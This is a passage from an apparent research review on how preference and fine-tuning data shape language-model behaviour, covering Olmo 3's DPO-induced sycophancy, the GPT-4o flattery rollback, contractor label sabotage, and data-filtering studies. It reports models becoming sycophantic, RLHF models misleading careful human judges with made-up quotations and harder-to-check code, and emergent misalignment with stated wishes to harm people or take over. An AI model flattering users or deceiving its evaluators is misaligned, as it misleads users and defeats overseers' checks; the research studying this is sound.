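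Swapping the labels nearly eliminated the behaviour, so the direction of the preference matters. But swapping also teaches the student to prefer the weaker model's answers, so it isn't a usable fix. The student's accuracy on the full question set fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer letter.

The model was already sycophantic before DPO. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The model gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT and 94.5% after all its training. DPO changed how the model responded to objections that offered no alternative. The test is also somewhat artificial, because the model had to answer with a single letter and could not defend its choice.

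### What the student takes from its teachers

On the same test, Blank and colleagues found that the two teachers, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, gave way in 13.6% and 0.6% of cases. The student trained on their delta pairs gave way in 38.1%, almost three times as often as the more sycophantic teacher. Simple imitation would not produce a rate this high. SFT on the chosen answers from the whole preference set raised the rate only to 21.3%, while six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones each raised it to at least 32%.

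The explanation they propose starts from the labels. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$\log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the stronger and weaker teachers would write answer $y$. An answer three times as likely to come from the stronger teacher gets a reward of 1.1. A rare behaviour can therefore get a high reward if the weaker teacher almost never shows it. The researchers approximate this for sycophancy by the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' rates, which for the Qwen3 pair is $\log(13.6/0.6) = 3.1$.

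To test the idea, they had nine teachers from three model families write new answers to the same prompts, and trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

Larger models were usually more sycophantic, though, so the log-ratio tends to rise with the gap in ability. Two pairs of teachers in which the smaller model gave way more often help to separate these explanations, but their results conflict. In the Olmo 2 family, the 7B model gave way more often than the 32B one, and choosing the 7B model's answers produced the more sycophantic student (17.9% against 11.9%), as the sycophancy explanation predicts. Qwen3-4B also gave way slightly more often than Qwen3-14B, but choosing the 14B model's answers produced a far more sycophantic student (24.5% against 6.6%). The choice of teachers clearly affects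 how sycophantic the student becomes, but it is less clear which difference between the teachers is responsible.

The formula also doesn't explain why the student's preference for one teacher's answers should carry over to prompts where a user disputes a fact. It describes how that preference forms on prompts like those in the training data, which almost never include such disputes.

The effect also appears in a second model. Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, was trained only on judged pairs, and DPO lowered its sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from the two Qwen3 teachers, DPO raised sycophancy to 27.0%.

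### Pairs that look harmless

A person checking the Olmo pairs for sycophancy would probably find nothing wrong. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. Blank and colleagues searched these for phrases people use to correct someone and found 257 candidates, from which a model picked out 11 that concerned facts. In those 11, the user typically asked for something the previous answer had missed. Both new answers added it, and the chosen one was simply better written.

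The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 score every pair for agreement with the user's opinion. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was the rejected one 89% of the time. One could reasonably conclude that this data teaches a model to correct its users.

Removing the preference pairs that seemed responsible for sycophancy didn't work either. Researchers have also tried filtering Olmo's SFT data. The method used on the preference pairs records how DPO changed the model's internal activations, then looks for pairs whose two answers differ in a similar way. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but removing as many as 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. Another method picked out the 25,000 delta pairs that seemed most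 likely to encourage giving way. Training on them with Olmo's settings produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

Training on random subsets of the delta pairs suggests why. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000, so each part of the data apparently contributes a little. Checking a random sample would help little, because there may be no bad examples to count.

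### When two teachers are too few

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) examined a related weakness, but measured benchmark scores rather than sycophancy. They started from the preference data for a 1B Olmo 2 model, in which many models wrote the answers and an LLM judge ranked them. They then generated new answers to the same prompts with five pairs of teacher models, always labelling the answer from the larger model in each pair as chosen.

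The original data raised the 1B model's average score by 4.8 points. The single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The researchers also trained six other models on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. The original data improved all six, while the single-pair data made three worse.

They trace the problem to superficial habits that distinguish the two teachers. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the stronger teacher's answers have some feature, such as bullet points, and a share $p_r$ of the weaker teacher's do. Someone who guessed the label from this feature alone would be right with probability

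$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Adding more data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. When many models write the answers and each is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, these differences partly cancel out.

On a set of school mathematics problems, one pair of teachers differed so much that a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly using only 11 formatting features. Students trained on single-pair data also became about 27 percentage points better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones than students trained on the judged data, but they did worse on benchmarks, which is a form of over-optimisation.

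The same formula shows how a reader can miss a pattern that still affects training. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 52% of chosen answers and 48% of rejected ones. In 100 pairs, the expected difference is 4 answers, and chance alone would typically shift it by about 7, so a person who read those pairs would miss the pattern even if they knew what to count. In 125,000 pairs, the expected difference is 5,000 and the chance variation is about 250.

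Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine teachers, still without a judge. This improved the average result for three of four students. Gemma2-2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, though it gained 3.8 with the original judged data.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Olmo 3 comparison, in which delta pairs alone did as well as judged pairs. Curci and colleagues used older and mostly smaller student models, and the Olmo team had removed many pairs with large differences in length. Neither team tested whether these differences between the studies explain the conflicting results.

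### What people decided and what outsiders could check

People at the Allen Institute made many of the decisions that shaped this data. They chose the teachers, the list of weaker models and the limit on length differences. They also capped the share of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, at 35%. To set the balance of topics, they designed nine mixtures by intuition and compared the results, because the effects were hard to predict. For example, adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding.

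Staff also judged finished models by putting their own questions to candidate versions, in what they call "vibe tests". They almost always preferred the version trained to give shorter answers, and the team chose it although it did worse on mathematics benchmarks. Human preferences therefore still influenced Olmo 3, but through a small number of judgements about whole models. Testers can find a fault this way that doesn't appear in any single preference pair, but only if they think to look for it. To notice the sycophancy, a tester would have had to dispute a correct answer.

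Blank and colleagues suggest using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or a judge that selects from a large pool of models. Matching the teachers requires knowing in advance which traits to measure, so it could miss an unwanted trait that nobody has thought of.

Outside researchers could trace the problem because the Allen Institute had released the model as it was after each training stage, along with the data and training code. With only the finished model, they could have measured the 33% rate but not shown that it arose during DPO. The data also let them train on each kind of pair separately, swap the labels and replace the teachers. The data released for Tülu 3 doesn't record which model wrote each answer, so the researchers could not calculate how sycophantic its teachers had been. Few other developers publish enough for this kind of study. The student models in this one all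 had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

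## Human feedback at OpenAI: contractors using AI and a flattering model

No person labelled the preference pairs for Olmo 3, but OpenAI still pays thousands of people to judge ChatGPT's answers, and it also trains on ratings from users. Some of these contractors secretly let an AI do their judging, and in April 2025 user ratings helped make an update to ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

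### The contractors

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible answers. OpenAI first uses a model to remove personal details, but acknowledges that some get through. Part of the contractors' job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and their guidance is that answers should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

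A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, drew on more internal documents and on accounts from three contractors who had worked on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. They are not allowed to use AI for their work. Other contractors check their submissions for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, too many dashes or very fast completion.

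The reviewers may not use AI either, including Grammarly and machine translation. Their instructions also forbid AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable. Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern of a person's work, and they must not tell that person why they suspect AI use, because the person could then hide it more easily.

Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one described seeing it "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired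 For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which quotes the article, reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this mattered much when hundreds of others were rating too. Cox does not name the companies, so OpenAI may never have received the bad labels.

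### How common is it?

The documents and Mercor's statement are good evidence that the ban exists, and the contractors' accounts are reasonable evidence that some people break it, but none of this shows how common violations are. The contractor who said "tons" of people had been caught was talking about a group of thousands, so the true number could be 1% of the group or much more. Another said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI-generated, the answer is usually yes. But people post examples that already look suspicious, so this reveals little about ordinary work.

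Dismissals are also a poor measure of AI use, because they miss everyone who hides it successfully and may include people who did nothing wrong. Suppose 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch half of them but also wrongly suspect 2% of the others. They would accuse 250 people correctly and 190 incorrectly.

Researchers have measured AI use on a different kind of task. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes a similar test with 168 workers on another platform, Prolific. In that test, 53% of the workers copied and pasted text.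 The classifier flagged 55% of their summaries and 9% of the others, or about a third overall.

Those figures don't apply to OpenAI's contractors. The 2023 workers had a tedious writing task that a chatbot could do well, and the Prolific researchers gave no instructions about AI. Contractors on OpenAI projects know they can lose the job for using AI, but they also have better models available. Their written critiques might reveal AI use. When they only click on one of two answers, there is no text to examine, so a reviewer has little evidence except the time they took.

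The damage depends on what the contractors do instead of judging the answers. A small amount of random labeling or sabotage shrinks the better answer's lead without reversing it. If 80% of honest raters would prefer answer A and 5% of raters deliberately choose the answer they think is worse, A still wins 77% of the time, which supports the saboteur's doubts.

Copied AI labels do more harm when a developer uses human labels to check an AI judge. In the earlier example of a biased judge, the AI picked model A's answers in 68% of pairs and people picked them in 60%, a bias of 8 points. If a quarter of the raters had secretly copied the AI, the human figure would have been 62% and the bias would have appeared to be 6 points. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers over-relied on an AI's explanations even though the researchers had warned them about its mistakes. Contractors who secretly consult a chatbot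 may well over-rely on it too, and nobody is measuring the effect.

### The GPT-4o update

Sincere ratings can also mislead a developer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

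OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changed how the model used memory (information saved from a user's earlier chats).

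Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The thumbs-up ratings in the study of Claude conversations described earlier fit this pattern.

A small calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer higher than a flattering one by $a$, and the other signals score the flattering one higher by $b$. If the other signals have a combined weight of $w$, the honest answer's lead is

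$$(1-w)\,a - w\,b$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$, the honest answer leads by 0.12 when $w$ is 0.2. If a second change raises $w$ to 0.4, the honest answer trails by 0.06, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing either change alone would have shown no problem. The numbers are invented, but the example matches OpenAI's description of several changes combining to favour flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new model, but this was hardly independent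 evidence, because thumbs-up ratings were now part of both the training and the test.

The best warning came from expert testers on staff who chatted with the model before release. Some said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague complaint from a few experts against good numbers from users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

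OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In the first post, it had said it would revise its use of feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither post includes a measurement of how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, though it comes from the people with the best access to the data.

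### Raters who check carefully and are still misled

Users who give a thumbs-up may not be trying to judge accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who were trying to do so, and paid them more for correct judgements.

They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. They compared each model after SFT with the same model after RLHF.

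For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on judgements of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. They trained the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a rater instead. A pilot study had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

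The final judges were always people. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and could read the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The judges did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. The table shows how often they were wrong overall, and how often they accepted an answer as correct on questions that both versions got wrong.

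| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. With the first reward model, the judges did worse than chance. They were not putting in less effort. The readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

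RLHF changed the model's answers in ways that made the judges' usual checks fail. Before RLHF, a wrong argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the model backed a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on running tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF had failed the judge's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

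Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was responsible.

The judges had only three minutes per question, and most people need far longer than that to read a passage of 5,000 tokens. This helps explain why they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. With an hour for each question, they might have caught many more errors. But three minutes is within the range that the Skywork annotators took for a label. The programming result is further from real RLHF because no human judgement went into the reward.

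Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In earlier work, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Their probe did little better than guessing on programs that a model wrote after RLHF.

The models in the experiment are small and long out of date. More recently, researchers have looked for faults in the preference data itself, before training a model on it.

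### Finding what the labels reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to turn tens of thousands of human choices into a short list of patterns that a person can read, without anyone having to guess the patterns beforehand.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house without a key. Answer A is a refusal and answer B gives instructions. The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. The researchers train a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so the features reflect how answers in that dataset tend to differ.

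At this point a feature is only a number. In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for one feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "refuses user's request". Using only this description, a smaller model then marks which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values.

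Neither step uses the human labels, so a developer could run both before paying any raters, to see what labels on those pairs could show. For instance, if both answers in every pair are polite, the labels can't show whether people prefer politeness.

The third step brings in the labels and fits the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers estimated from the data. Including $\ell$ stops a general taste for long answers from passing as a taste for something else. If $\beta$ is −0.4 and the answers are otherwise evenly matched, a rise of one standard deviation in $z$ lowers A's chance of winning from 50% to 40%.

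Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. The table shows how many percentage points some traits added to or subtracted from an answer's chance of winning, with length held equal. LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's crowdworker data, and Community Alignment is a set of comparisons by people in five countries.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
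| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers had opposite preferences on harmful requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on conflicting signals. The Community Alignment annotators disliked the topic of sustainability, but about three quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they disliked it because it had nothing to do with the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

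The researchers then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. A small reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 labels reversed, it chose the safe answer in 46.2% of cases, and its other abilities did not measurably change. A person still had to decide that the voters were wrong. In Coyne's terms, overruling them makes sense if raters are there to extend the developer's judgement, but not if they have the authority to settle the question.

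The features explain much of people's choices, achieving about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment annotators had written down the reasons for their choices, which the method didn't use. An active feature matched the written reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, because embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is correct. Their method could show that raters like a confident tone, but it would be unlikely to show that raters had accepted invented statistics, as the judges did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

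*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of traits instead. An AI annotator decides which answer in a pair shows a trait more, such as which is more verbose, and the researchers compare its decisions with the human choices. Their measure, strength, is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which both the annotator and the human picked one answer. If people choose the more verbose answer in 60% of those pairs, kappa is 0.2, and if those pairs are 80% of the total, strength is 0.16.

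That happens to be the value they found for verbosity on Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and factual correctness only 0.11, although people may find correctness harder to judge than formatting. On MultiPref, where several groups labelled the same pairs, verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. So replacing the experts with GPT-4-Turbo would have strengthened the preference for long answers. These are correlations, and an annotator who prefers long answers may be looking for the detail they contain.

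Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also used sparse autoencoders, applying them to the preference data released with Olmo 3. They found that training on this data weakened the model's safeguards and made it more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues had seen little reason to expect sycophancy when they read individual pairs from the same data, which is a good argument for looking at patterns across the whole set.

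### Do people reward flattery?

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update relies partly on the idea that people reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separating flattery from justified agreement, such as confirming a user's correct statement that Paris is the capital of France.

They used a language model to find claims in users' messages, judge whether each claim was valid, and score how far each answer agreed with it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. People labelled 398 examples to check the model, and it matched their verdicts on about 92%. They then ran the model on 41,783 examples from three datasets. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

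| Claims by users | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and a tie was the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference comes from cases where the user was right. But if most users in a dataset are right, agreeing usually wins, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

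The Chatbot Arena column is most relevant to OpenAI because its votes, like thumbs-up ratings, come from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. These users favoured agreement most strongly on one of the subjects where agreement does harm, such as a quarrel in which the user is in the wrong. Community Alignment annotators, whose task was designed to bring out different values, slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend using more representative groups of raters and checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training.

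Better labels would still leave other causes of sycophancy, such as AI judges, which can also reward it. When the researchers trained a small model with judges told to favor values such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the judges were told to play those values down. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

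Without any training, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI had similarly reported in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

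## Filtering fine-tuning data: experiments on Olmo and Gemini

Data filtering means finding the examples that taught a model an unwanted behaviour in fine-tuning, deleting them and training again. It relies on a limited number of examples being responsible. That was not the case for Olmo 3's sycophancy, which persisted when Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 preference pairs. In two 2026 studies of SFT data, filtering also often did little, though it worked for refusals and for misbehaviour that came from one distinct batch of bad examples.

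### Ranking 25,000 examples

Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reproduced Olmo 3's SFT stage at a small scale. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model, as it was before SFT, on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for Olmo 3 Think. To save computing power, they left the model's own parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter.

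Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviours that became more common after this training: using bold type and lists, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 questions and a scoring guide, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

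They then scored every training example for how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour, a process called training data attribution. The simplest method used an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each example and scored it from −5 to 5. At three and a half minutes per example, a person would need about 1,450 hours to score them all for one behaviour.

Two other methods used the model's internal activations. For the first, a probe, a larger Olmo model wrote one set of answers that strongly showed a behaviour and another that showed the opposite. The researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish the activations on the two sets, then applied it to the training examples. The second, the activation method, measured how SFT had changed the model's activations on questions that bring out the behaviour. It gave high scores to training examples on which the activations had changed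 similarly.

The most elaborate method estimated each example's influence, meaning how much the behaviour would change if that example counted slightly more in training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the usual formula:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behaviour, $w_m$ is the weight of example $m$, and $\ell_m$ is the loss on it. The gradients $\nabla\phi$ and $\nabla\ell_m$ give the rates at which $\phi$ and $\ell_m$ change with each parameter. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises as the parameters move, so a parameter change that would raise this loss steeply counts for less.

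Suppose a model had only two parameters and $H$ could be ignored. If $\nabla\ell_m$ is (−0.2, −0.1), training on the example raises both parameters. If $\nabla\phi$ is (3, −1), raising the first parameter strengthens the behaviour and raising the second weakens it. The influence is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so on balance the example promotes the behaviour. For a real model $H$ is too large to compute, so Rosser and Lee approximated it with a method called EK-FAC.

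For each behaviour and method, they deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores, trained a new adapter on the rest and repeated the tests. They later did the same with 25%. As a control, they deleted the same number of examples at random, since training on less data can change a model no matter which examples are removed.

### A test with known bad examples

Rosser and Lee also tried the methods on emergent misalignment, a behaviour whose cause they knew. It is broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a model trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on bad medical or career advice can have a similar effect, but training on good advice about the same subjects doesn't, so fine-tuning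 alone is not the cause.

The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They asked the trained model eight questions 100 times each, and 18.72% of its answers were misaligned. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How examples were chosen | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
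| Influence estimates | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge missed only 163 bad examples, and the model trained on the remaining data gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. Filtering by influence estimates did little better than random deletion. It removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but the resulting model misbehaved twice as often.

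One possible reason is that some bad examples do more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Deleting a random fifth barely changed this rate. Deleting the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. So influence estimates carry some information, although they did poorly in Rosser and Lee's test.

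Paulo and colleagues also found that a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, made a model roughly as misaligned as the full set did. A filter that catches 95% of the bad examples could therefore still fail if the data contains little else. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, the 163 bad examples the judge missed were mixed with 5,837 ordinary conversations, which probably weakened their effect.

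*Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that deleting the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment. However, some simple activation-based methods failed when the training data were unlike the test questions, as with a set of school mathematics problems.

Rosser and Lee's test was fairly easy. Half of the data were bad, all the bad examples concerned finance, and the judge mostly had to tell reckless investment tips from ordinary chat. The test shows that the methods can work when a behaviour comes from one recognisable kind of example, but bad data can be much harder to recognise. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

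### "Your feelings are valid"

On the ordinary SFT data, the same methods clearly reduced only one of the seven behaviours, refusal. For the other six, deleting the top 10% of examples did no better than deleting a random 10%, except for one apparent improvement that turned out to be misleading. Deleting 25% helped little more.

The exception was a model trained after the probe had picked out examples that cite ethical frameworks. It cited ethical frameworks less, but it also scored like the untrained model on every other behaviour. The training had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant, so the lower score may simply reflect a worse model.

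The most surprising result is that the retrained model told users their feelings were valid as often as before. Only 50 of the 25,000 training examples, about 0.2%, combine the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting the top 10% removes 2,500 examples, and even a weak ranking should include nearly all of those 50 among them.

For the behaviour of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted progressively more examples in the order the judge had ranked them. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they deleted examples at random.

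Rosser and Lee also tried editing the data. Bold type is easy to find because asterisks mark it, so they removed the asterisks and trained again. The share of answers with bold type did not fall, but a commenter who quickly repeated the experiment with Claude's help cast doubt on this result. The commenter suggested that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding examples, and found that removing bold from other examples did reduce the share. The commenter also found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before SFT, compared with 29% in the original experiment, perhaps because the questions were different.

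The judge's prompt may explain part of the failure. It instructed Gemini to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning. These could plausibly encourage a model to present both sides, but they have little to do with bold type. The prompt can't explain the whole failure, though, because the probe and the other methods also failed without it.

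Rosser and Lee's copy also behaved much less like an assistant than the released Olmo 3. By their measure, 49% of its answers were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 14.5% before SFT and 98% for the released model. With 100 questions per behaviour, modest effects of filtering would be hard to detect. Full SFT on the whole dataset might also teach behaviours more firmly than training a small adapter on 1% of it, and filtering could have a different effect.

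### Training on code alone

If particular examples taught the model to validate feelings or present both sides, a model trained without those examples should do neither. To test this, Rosser and Lee trained some new adapters only on coding problems and others only on reasoning and science problems.

Nearly all the behaviours appeared anyway. A model fine-tuned only on programming exercises leaned liberal and presented both sides of a question. It used bold type and validated feelings more than it had before fine-tuning, but less than the model trained on the full sample. It did not refuse more often.

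This is probably because the model had already learned most of these behaviours before SFT. Olmo 3's pre-training ends with a stage called mid-training, in which the model is trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. This text includes data from Tülu 3, some of which also went into Olmo 3's SFT set. Even if an example is deleted from the SFT data, the model has already learned from similar ones during mid-training.

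Rosser and Lee looked for these behaviours in the model before SFT. That model often wanders off topic, so they started its answer with "Okay, ", a common opening in its reasoning. This moved every behaviour except refusal towards its level after SFT. Some behaviours reached that level, but bold type and validating feelings did not. In another test, they cut off a fine-tuned model's answer just before a behaviour appeared and had the earlier model continue it. The earlier model usually showed the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings.

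So SFT seems mostly to have made the model act as an assistant more consistently, and the other behaviours came with that. This doesn't fully explain the result on feelings, because SFT did seem to teach that behaviour and filtering still failed to remove it.

As a stricter test, Rosser and Lee started from an Olmo 3 model that had not been through mid-training and trained it four times as long. It showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, but still not as well as the researchers had expected. So mid-training explains at most part of the shortfall.

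### Behaviours that filtering can remove

Refusal is different because the model seems to learn it only from examples of refusing. To confirm this, Rosser and Lee took the quarter of the SFT data that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal and added it to the coding problems. The model trained on this mixture refused harmful requests again, and did so more often than a model trained on the full sample without the top 10%.

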